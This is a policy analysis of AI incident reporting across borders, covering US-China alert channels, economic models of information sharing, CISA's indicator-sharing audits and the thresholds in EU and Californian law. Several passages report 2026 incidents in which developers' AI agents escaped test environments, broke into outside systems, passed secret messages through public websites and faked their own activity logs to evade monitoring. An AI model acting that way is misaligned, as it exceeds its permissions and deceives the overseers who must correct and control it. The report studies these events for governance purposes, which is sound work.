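So members of the network would agree on what an incident is but not hear about most of those at leading developers. Thurnherr acknowledges that less detailed cyber reports might be safe to share. She also acknowledges that her categories are broad, and none quite fits the 2026 break-ins, in which the developer's own model was the intruder. A short notice that agents were escaping through a certain kind of test environment would have been much less risky to share than a detailed description of OpenAI's defences, though both might count as reports of a cyber incident.

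She also expected the advice to change if the institutes gained the power to compel companies to share information. Europe and several American states now require some reports, but these go to offices other than the institutes.

### The case for including China

A channel without China would miss developers whose models people use all over the world. OpenRouter is a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter figures relayed by Huxiu, Chinese models there were processing 61.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a week, about three times the American total. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. These second-hand figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are a poor guide to the whole market, but they show that many programmers would want to hear about a flaw in a Chinese model.

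Hugging Face, for example, analysed its attack logs with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone may download the model, so no alliance can recall it. If Z.ai had known of a fault that made the model misread such logs, Hugging Face would have needed the warning during the emergency.

Another argument concerns accidents that look like attacks. Imagine that OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead of an Australian portal. Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company that does work for the US military, and might reasonably have concluded that the American government was behind it. A message saying "this was a company's test, and it has stopped" could calm things down without revealing anything about the model. (OpenAI would first have to recognise its own agents.)

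Rival states have agreed to share incident information before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, but neither had to explain how its weapons worked.

The record with China is less encouraging, because setting up a channel has not ensured that both sides use it. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests, but the regular talks lapsed within a few years. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

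### What a notice to Beijing or Washington would contain

The most specific plan is an undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*. Under it, either government would notify the other if an AI system caused:

- death or serious harm to more than one person,
- economic losses above $200,000, or
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or disruption of it for more than an hour.

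The notice would go through existing secure contact points within 48 hours of the incident. It would include a model card (the developer's summary of what the model can do and how well it works), the nature of the failure, whether it had been contained, its effects and the next steps. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and without penalty. National AI institutions would coordinate the exchange, and developers from both countries would review the reports together.

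The list of contents is sensible and short enough to complete in a crisis, but the triggers need more work. One successful fraud with a cloned voice could cost more than $200,000, and neither government needs to hear about every such case. Yet the triggers leave out near misses, even those that come close to catastrophe. The deadline is also a problem because it runs from the incident rather than from its discovery. The joint review looks hardest to arrange, since engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek would be reading about each other's failures while their governments argue about distillation.

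American officials have set a vaguer threshold. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a system for flagging incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu identifies the obvious dispute over who decides whether a threat is serious enough, and says China wants equal terms instead of a threshold that one side sets.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, asked for a firmer arrangement in October. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it argued that the two countries first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens when somebody fails to report. It gave no numbers, but its attention to consequences differs from the American memo, which would rely on goodwill.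 The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who suggested that California could try cooperation first while Washington moved more slowly.

### The official talks in late 2026

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who thought the two countries could cooperate on crisis management and shared cybersecurity weaknesses, despite accusations of theft.

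A near miss had become public two days earlier. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that in the spring an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced an assessment that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the assessment and found it baseless. Neither government has linked this to the talks, and the timing may be a coincidence, but the incident is the best illustration of what the channel might be for. The memo's triggers would not have required a notice, because nobody was harmed.

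The US and Chinese governments announced a deal at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

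China takes nearly the opposite view. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). China sounded warmer about the bilateral talks in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These positions are compatible as long as the bilateral channel only passes on warnings.

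On 10 November, Bessent confirmed the plan for direct alerts and said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

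Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and his government had tightened chip controls again that week (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He did not announce that the incident channel had opened. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

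Gilad Abiri argued in a Chinese-language Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. Agreeing on this would require much more of both governments than setting up a telephone line.

### Countries with little to trade

Most countries have no leading AI developer and will suffer from AI failures they can't investigate. Intelligence partners usually expect something in return for what they share, and a country with no secrets from AI labs has to offer something else.

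A country that uses a foreign AI model could offer reports and logs from users such as a Kenyan hospital or an Indonesian bank, which see how the model behaves with local patients, customers and languages. Its government could promise to collect these quickly if the developer's government promises to explain what caused the incident. This bargain is weak because a country in the middle of an emergency will probably hand over the logs anyway.

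A country can make a more lasting contribution by testing models, because it can repeat the tests on each new one. An institute in Singapore or Nairobi can find failures in Tamil or Swahili that American testers would miss. But testing takes trained people and money. The World Internet Conference found that lower-income countries were particularly weak in technical testing, and urged better-equipped countries to share tools that others could maintain themselves.

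A government can also make access to its market conditional on prompt warnings. The European Union is big enough to do this alone. If a small country tried it, a developer might leave, and the country's hospitals and businesses would lose the product. Several small countries could put the same notification clause in their public contracts, which would make leaving more expensive.

Some countries have unusual advantages in bargaining for AI warnings. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a satellite ground station that American intelligence relies on, so the Five Eyes already accepts very different kinds of contributions. But neither asset was meant for obtaining AI warnings, and a government would have to decide that the warnings justified using it that way.

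Alliance-only sharing is least attractive to countries outside the alliances, which often use both American and Chinese models. Originator control could stop Australia from passing an American warning to Indonesia. These countries could turn to China instead. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. If those partnerships came to include incident warnings, Indonesia might get warnings about Chinese models from Beijing but learn about incidents with American models from news reports. This is partly why Singapore wants a pilot open to any interested country.

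### Evidence that would change minds

Supporters of alliance-only sharing should reconsider if China sent prompt warnings about failures that American agencies had not already detected, and outside engineers could confirm the details. One good warning might be luck or a gesture before a summit, but steady warnings over a year or two would be hard to dismiss. Another reason to reconsider would be a serious failure of a Chinese model that spread through allied countries without any warning from those countries' intelligence services.

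Those who want China included should reconsider if Chinese officials left alerts unanswered, or stayed silent while a Chinese model was visibly causing harm abroad. An attack that used a flaw soon after Beijing had received a private warning about it would be a stronger reason to reconsider, although investigators would have to rule out that the attackers had found the flaw themselves. The two governments could begin by sharing information about flaws that developers have already fixed. This would carry little risk, but it would also be weak evidence that either country would share information the other still needed.

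The public record of 2026 does not settle whether to share incident information with rival states. The four developers whose agents are known to have broken into other organisations' systems are all American. A channel without China might have missed very little this year, or Chinese developers may have had similar incidents and faced less pressure from journalists and outside researchers to admit them.

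## Will rivals share without being compelled?

Rules on which companies and governments may read incident reports achieve little if nobody sends any. The best evidence on whether competitors will share reports voluntarily comes from computer security. Economists began modelling the question soon after the first ISACs opened, and American auditors have since counted how many members of a government scheme contribute to it.

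### Free riding between two firms

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each protect one set of data, such as a customer list. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share with the other. Its chance of a breach falls as it spends more and as it receives more knowledge from the other firm. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so a firm keeps spending until the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss.

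Suppose first that an outside body forces both firms to share. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner improves a firm's safety as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend 10 alone and must share half of what it learns, each ends up spending about 6.7, because the knowledge it receives from its partner is worth the other 3.3. Each firm is as safe as before but spends a third less.

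In other versions, sharing can make a firm safer or slightly less safe. In one numerical example, a firm that starts receiving its partner's knowledge cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. Its total costs, including expected losses, still fall. Enforced sharing therefore leaves both firms better off, but it might not achieve the reduction in breaches that a government wanted.

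In Gordon and colleagues' model, firms that choose for themselves how much to share end up sharing nothing. The model leaves out the risk of leaking secrets, so that risk doesn't explain the result. When firm A shares more, firm B spends less on its own security, so B learns less and has less to share in return. A therefore does better by sharing less, and the same is true for B. (The paper's formula for this result has the wrong sign, but its text and the steps of its proof both show that sharing raises the sharer's costs.) Gordon and colleagues also assumed that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach. Real firms often win customers from a breached rival, which gives them another reason not to share.

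For AI incidents, though, the model may be too pessimistic in assuming that a partner's knowledge replaces a firm's own spending. That is reasonable if the partner sends a finished fix, but a warning can lead the firm to spend more. For example, a developer that hears that agents can escape through a program for storing software packages will probably spend more on checking its own copy. Gordon and colleagues mention only in a footnote that sharing could raise spending, and they call this unrealistic. But if A's warning does lead B to spend more, B learns more and has more to send back, so A gains by sharing. Voluntary sharing therefore looks more promising for warnings than for fixes.

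### Competition can also encourage sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) added competition for customers. In its model, two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm that shares information about its breaches loses customers when that information leaks. Sharing also helps its rival, whose security becomes cheaper and whose customers feel safer knowing that the two firms cooperate. With stronger demand, the rival raises its prices, and the firm that shared can then charge more too. Up to a point, it gains more from higher prices than it loses from leaks, so the firms share some of their information. They never share all of it, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that leaks cost a firm little at first and a great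 deal when it shares everything.

They found that firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because those firms gain the most from weaker price competition. Larger firms also share more. Firms that share more also spend more on security, whereas Gordon and colleagues had found that they spend less. These results depend on customers reacting well to the cooperation. If it makes customers trust the firms less, neither firm shares anything.

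The leading AI models are fairly close substitutes and their developers are large, so on this account the developers should share a lot. But customers cannot see most of what developers exchange. A hospital choosing between two models can find out that both developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but not which has contributed anything. A developer therefore earns its customers' trust by joining and gains little more by sharing information. The firms also benefit through higher prices, which customers and competition authorities would not welcome.

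Leaks like those in the model have happened in practice. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the security firm NGSS cut its ties with CERT, the American reporting centre, in January 2003. NGSS said CERT had told outsiders, including potential competitors, about flaws that NGSS had reported to it. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

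### What changes when companies meet again

AI developers deal with each other for years, which gives them a reason to share that they wouldn't have in a single exchange. Suppose companies A and B each know something the other could use. A report is worth 6 to the company that receives it, and the sender loses 4 through staff time, leaked secrets and embarrassment.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
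| A shares | Both gain 2 | A loses 4, B gains 6 |
| A withholds | A gains 6, B loses 4 | Neither gains anything |

A saves 4 by withholding, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so in a single round neither sends a report, although both would have gained if both had shared.

Rivals that expect to meet again can each share for as long as the other does and stop for good if the other withholds. This works only if they care enough about the future. Suppose a report costs its sender 4 and is worth 6 to the recipient, so each company gains 2 in a round when both share. Let w be the weight a company puts on the next round, so that at w = 0.9 a gain of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Sharing in every round is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − w). Withholding while the other shares earns 6 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good as withholding if w is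 at least 4/6, the cost of a report divided by its value.

The weight also depends on how likely a next round is. If a company expects to pull far ahead of its rivals or leave the group within a year, its weight may fall below 4/6 no matter how patient its managers are.

B also has to notice that A withheld something, which is difficult because silence usually means that nothing happened. Suppose w is 0.9 and B notices with probability p. A company that always shares can expect a total gain of 20. One that always withholds gains 6 a round until B notices, for an expected total of 6/(0.1 + 0.9p). The two totals are equal when p is about 0.22, so B has to catch a little more than one withheld report in five for sharing to be the better choice. If B catches only one in ten, a company can expect to gain nearly 32 by withholding, so it has no reason to share.

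Outsiders caught many of the incidents in 2026, including a newspaper in Google's case and Transluce in one of OpenAI's. Journalists and independent researchers may do more to keep rivals honest with each other than any clause in a membership agreement. In *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), Naghizadeh and Liu modeled this problem as a repeated game in which firms cannot directly observe one another's honesty. They found that firms can keep sharing information if they all see the same assessments of who has shared, even when those assessments are sometimes wrong.

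Sharing can be easier to sustain in a larger group, if the group can expel members. In a group of six, each company receives five reports worth 30 in total. If writing one report for all five readers still costs 4, a company that withholds it risks losing 26 a round to save 4, so it will share even if w is as low as 0.13. But each extra reader could leak the report or use it to compete. If each extra reader adds another 4 to the cost, the threshold rises back to 4/6. And if the group can't expel anyone, a company that never contributes can keep reading the others' reports.

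### Rivals with different amounts to tell

Competitors often run the same software, so either of them may find a flaw that threatens both. Khouzani, Pham and Cid modelled this in *Strategic Discovery and Sharing of Vulnerabilities in Competitive Environments* (2014). In their model, firms first decide how much to spend looking for flaws and then how many of their discoveries to share. A firm that keeps a discovery to itself can protect its own systems while its rival stays exposed. A firm that expects to receive its rival's discoveries also has less reason to look for flaws itself.

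One proposal is a mediator that receives both firms' discoveries and controls what it passes on, so that neither firm loses its advantage by taking part. This requires no payment. The simplest version would be a swap, in which the mediator tells each firm about one flaw it didn't know of for each one it supplied.

Swaps suit companies that find roughly the same number of flaws. A leading AI developer will probably find more than it receives, because it tests the most capable models first. Suppose it sends three reports for each one it gets. Using the earlier figures, it loses 12 and gains 6 each round, a net loss of 6. Patience doesn't help, because it would lose in every future round too. If it loses only 1 for each report it sends, perhaps because it can leave out the details of its model, it loses 3 and gains 6, a net gain of 3.

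Payment could work as well. At the original cost, the company that receives three reports and sends one gains 14, so it could pay the leader 7 a round and both would be better off. AI developers may find it awkward to pay a competitor for reporting its own failure, but a common fund that covered the cost of preparing reports would have much the same effect.

### Who contributed to Automated Indicator Sharing

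CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a good test of what happens when members who contribute get the same thing as members who only read. Since 2016, members' computers have used it to exchange "indicators", such as the address of a server that attackers use. The service is free, CISA removes the sender's name unless the sender agrees to show it, and the 2015 law behind the service protects companies from liability when they follow its procedures. A company should have much less to lose by sending an indicator than by telling rivals about a failed AI test.

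Even so, very few participants shared indicators in the early years. An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), found that 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018, while the rest only received them.

The DHS inspector general's 2024 audit covered the collapse between 2020 and 2022. A 2025 follow-up, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives the figures for each year.

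| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Half of AIS's participants, about 150 organisations, left in 2021, but the volume of shared information fell by less than a fifth. In 2022, a single federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped contributing, and AIS lost nearly all of its volume. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private security platform, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all members.

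The agency left because of what the 2024 audit called "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS. It is less clear why the others left. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says the inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. At least one major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research. CISA also stopped promoting the service in May 2022, without explanation, but most of the participants who left had already gone by then.

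Poor information may have discouraged participation. In the 2020 audit, 11 of the 17 participants questioned said that the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. An engineer given only a server address can't tell whether blocking it will stop an attack or cut off a customer. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found the same problem in 2019 and 2020, when the volume of indicators was rising. The inspector general thought the shortage of contributors was the main obstacle to better information, and the poor information probably gave AIS members little reason to contribute.

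Bad management also contributed to AIS's failure. In 2018 it had no dedicated staff, and its manager spent a fifth of her time on it. Organisations also had other ways to warn each other. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments, found that sharing of cyber threat information improved in 2023 and 2024. Officials also shared information through email, written reports, meetings and a top-secret system, and in May 2024 the Treasury launched a feed designed for financial institutions. Some of the information that AIS lost may have moved to channels where senders had a better idea of who was reading.

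### What organisations say when asked

Surveys of why companies withhold information are scarce and mostly old. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in the trade magazine *InformationWeek*, in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

A 2010 study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency asked practitioners which obstacles to sharing information mattered most. They ranked poor-quality information and the risk to their reputation near the top, and ranked several obstacles that researchers often wrote about much lower.

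In 2025 the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants what they thought of it. Only ten replied, all private companies. They said they found AIS useful, but satisfied members were probably the most likely to answer. CISA officials said federal agencies had given them several reasons for not sharing more. Some agencies didn't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and others doubted they had anything new to offer. Many wanted to share only with other agencies or with their own sector. The officials also said security products often didn't support the format AIS used. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, an earlier joint report said some agencies held back because sharing might jeopardise their current operations.

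Most of these reasons have nothing to do with commercial rivalry. An AI developer would have all of them, and would also fear helping its competitors.

Another difficulty is that threat feeds, the lists of indicators that security companies sell or give away, can have little in common. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) found almost no overlap between feeds from two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators matched. When the same indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor typically listed it about a month after the other.

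Low overlap suggests that organisations could learn a great deal by pooling their information, unless much of it is wrong or useless. But it also makes free riders hard to catch. If two companies rarely see the same attack, neither can usually tell when the other has withheld one, and the chance of noticing may be far below the 0.22 in the worked example. AI developers may catch free riders more easily because they share some suppliers. A supplier can connect two cases, as the testing contractor Irregular did with Meta's and Anthropic's.

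### How experts ranked information sharing

AI security specialists want much more sharing than there is. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among dozens of proposals. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance.

The researchers drew up about 60 ideas from five interviews. Fourteen experts then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added more ideas and rated each idea's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each idea would take, and the researchers counted the projects already working on it. To calculate an idea's cost-effectiveness, they added one to the number of existing projects, multiplied that by the effort, and divided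 the importance by the result.

The ranking is sensitive to small changes in individual scores. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted a 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100, to match the wording of their scoring guide. With fourteen scorers, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a proposal's average by more than six points, and the top two proposals were 0.14 points apart.

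"Information and incident sharing" also combines several proposals that the experts scored separately. Its second place seems to come from a proposal for governments to share intelligence about threats with AI developers, which scored 46.75. An organisation like an ISAC, through which developers, other companies and governments would share with each other, scored 37.89, enough for about seventh place. It did far worse on cost-effectiveness, scoring 0.08. The sixth place for cost-effectiveness seems to come from a proposal to recommend procedures for sharing incidents, which scored 0.59. Of these proposals, the experts most favoured having governments share intelligence with developers, and they thought agreeing on procedures would be quite cost-effective. They were less enthusiastic about a body that would need rivals to share with each other.

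Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits. The paper discloses this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Irregular has more to gain from the paper's advice on testing than from its advice on sharing. Half of the workshop's experts came from industry, but their support for sharing doesn't mean their employers would be the first to share. In the worked example, too, both companies want an exchange but neither sends a report.

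### Making it worth sending a report

Membership rules could require a minimum contribution, as Gekker and colleagues suggest. They also propose charging fees and making access to benefits depend on reporting incidents. The theory supports a minimum, since a company that must contribute to stay a member can no longer free-ride. But AIS shows the risk of counting the wrong thing. A member that must file four reports a year can easily meet the quota with four harmless ones. Somebody has to judge whether a report helped its readers, and CISA has moved in this direction by attaching its own opinion score to each indicator. An AI group could ask recipients whether a warning led them to check or change anything.

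Tiered access is a gentler incentive than the threat of expulsion. Everyone could receive a short warning about an urgent danger, while only companies that contribute would receive the full account and be able to question the engineers who wrote it. AIS gave contributors and readers the same feed, so it is poor evidence on whether tiers would have attracted more contributors, but the worked example suggests they would. Companies with few incidents, including small developers, would need another way to keep full access, such as testing a fix or lending an analyst.

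A group can also give contributors something immediately, so that they don't have to trust others to return the favor later. If sending a report brings back help worth more than 4, a company should send it even if it never expects to deal with the group again. The help might be an analysis of the company's logs, a list of similar cases, or a match like the one Hugging Face needed for its server name. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat feeds and found that they cared most about saving their analysts' time, so a service that did some of the analysis would be attractive. This is probably the best remedy to try first because no member has to punish another, but it does require money to hire staff who know both AI and computer security.

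Gordon and colleagues considered a more elaborate incentive. The group would charge each firm for its partner's actual losses from breaches and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses it would expect if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about the other's security as much as its own, and on average the charges and subsidies would cancel out. But the group would have to know every member's losses and how its spending affected its risk. AI developers can hardly estimate these figures themselves, let alone agree to reveal them.

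Enforced sharing helps both firms in the model of Gordon and colleagues, but they assume that enforcement costs nothing. An order to share is not much stronger than a request if it carries no penalty and nobody checks who obeys it. In January 2016, for example, the White House told federal departments to take an active part in AIS. The number of federal participants reached 52 in 2020 but had fallen to 18 by 2024, although some agencies still received the information through another CISA service. The agency that had contributed the most stopped contributing.

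Laws with penalties should work better than voluntary sharing, at least for facts that somebody else can verify. If an agent enters another organisation's systems, the victim's logs may provide evidence against a developer that failed to report it. But the victim can't learn from those logs that an engineer at the developer noticed the agents leaving each other messages six weeks earlier. The developer can keep that to itself with little risk, so a group that wants to hear about it will have to offer something in return.

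## Which events should cross a border, and how soon

A reporting law covers only the events it defines. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants narrow definitions, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm that lawmakers set with help from the companies that will have to report. It argues that a broad definition would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that a vague one would lead companies to report different things. Under its approach, companies would share near misses mostly through voluntary channels. GovAI wants the law to cover near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

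Both sides accept that near misses matter for safety. They disagree about whether companies would volunteer them and whether officials could handle the volume. The FMF's position on volume has some support. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. At a similar rate, a developer that runs thousands of tests a year would have thousands of events to report, although those ten runs may have been unusually bad.

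An authority could collect near misses widely at home and send abroad only those that matter elsewhere, such as those caused by a flaw in software that foreign hospitals also use. Somebody would have to sort the reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

### Where the law waits for harm

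The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 each list four kinds of reportable event. Sidhu and colleagues quote both lists.

| Law | Reportable event | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to a person's health | Yes |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| AI Act | Breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | The breach is enough |
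| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

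SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a thief copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to tell California as long as nobody had yet been hurt. The European code of practice covers more than either law, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies to copied weights and cyberattacks.

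The AI Act does not clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died, the platform recovered, and the damage to property was probably not "serious". Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. The Act also exempts pre-release research and testing on models, which might cover the unreleased prototype but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

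California officials thought the break-in fell outside SB 53 too. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson later told Mission Local, which published the article, that the law does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

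Snow was plainly right about three of the four triggers. The fourth, deception, is less clear. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like evading a developer's monitoring. The statute exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was meant to elicit it. The other triggers have no such exception, although Pho describes all the triggers as limited to events outside an evaluation. LawAI describes OpenAI's test as measuring offensive hacking, so the exception may not apply. The state would then have to argue that the deception did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow also spoke 16 days before outside researchers published their analysis of the agents' behaviour.

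State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

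Smaller events fall further below the threshold for a serious incident. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as message boards. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, compared this with the AI Act's four categories of serious incident and found that only harm to property arguably applied. Other developers still had good reason to want to know, since their own agents might do the same. OpenAI, whose officials had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks, said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

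SB 53 requires large developers to send California confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries describe what might go wrong, and a developer whose agent later misbehaves internally may still not have to report the incident.

The American federal guidance comes closest to what GovAI wants, although it is voluntary. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. By this definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident in May, when its agents began leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission.

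"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a web page the agent read. Developers can usually work out whether an attacker caused an action, but victims often can't. In July Hugging Face could not tell whether a criminal had directed the agents in its systems, so a rule for victims would have to cover both possibilities.

### Ten incidents on paper

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, then tried them on ten real cases. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

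1. AI helped to cause the event. If not, the assessor discards it.
2. No exclusion applies, such as an existing legal exemption for military systems.
3. The event involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control. Any of these triggers immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. The event shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. If so, the assessor judges them together.
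5. Harm has occurred in a recognised category and reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the event requires countries to coordinate.
7. Permanent damage in one country has further effects in others.
8. A near miss has revealed a failure that also threatens other systems or countries.

An assessor escalates an incident if it meets the third criterion, or if it involves severe harm and requires countries to coordinate. "Alert" is for incidents that fall short of this but reveal a wider risk or matter in more than one country. For these, governments share information or offer help.

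| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Some chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
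| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
| Israeli forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate |
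| A pro-Russian network of over 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate |

Some of these outcomes don't follow from the rules. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any category, but that they escalated both. The rules, applied literally, would have produced two alerts. The Claude Code case triggered immediate escalation, although espionage is not obviously help with weapons, stolen weights or a loss of control. One entry in the AI Incident Database also counts towards both Russian cases, so the ten incidents overlap.

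A single case in a desk exercise like this can reveal a gap in a rule. The Grok images, for example, show that a law that judges each image separately will miss the combined effect of millions of them. But the exercise can't measure how often the rules would catch real incidents. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases to cover known dangers, designed the rules and scored the results themselves, with no independent answers to check them against. They asked what an assessor would have known at different times, which reduces hindsight bias, and varied details such as the number of countries affected. However, the three discarded cases were ruled out by the military exclusion or because AI was not a confirmed cause, so the exercise hardly tested whether the rules would ignore a trivial AI failure.

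Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Giving the same ten files to regulators in five countries and comparing their answers would be an inexpensive next step.

They identify four design patterns that make existing rules miss incidents:

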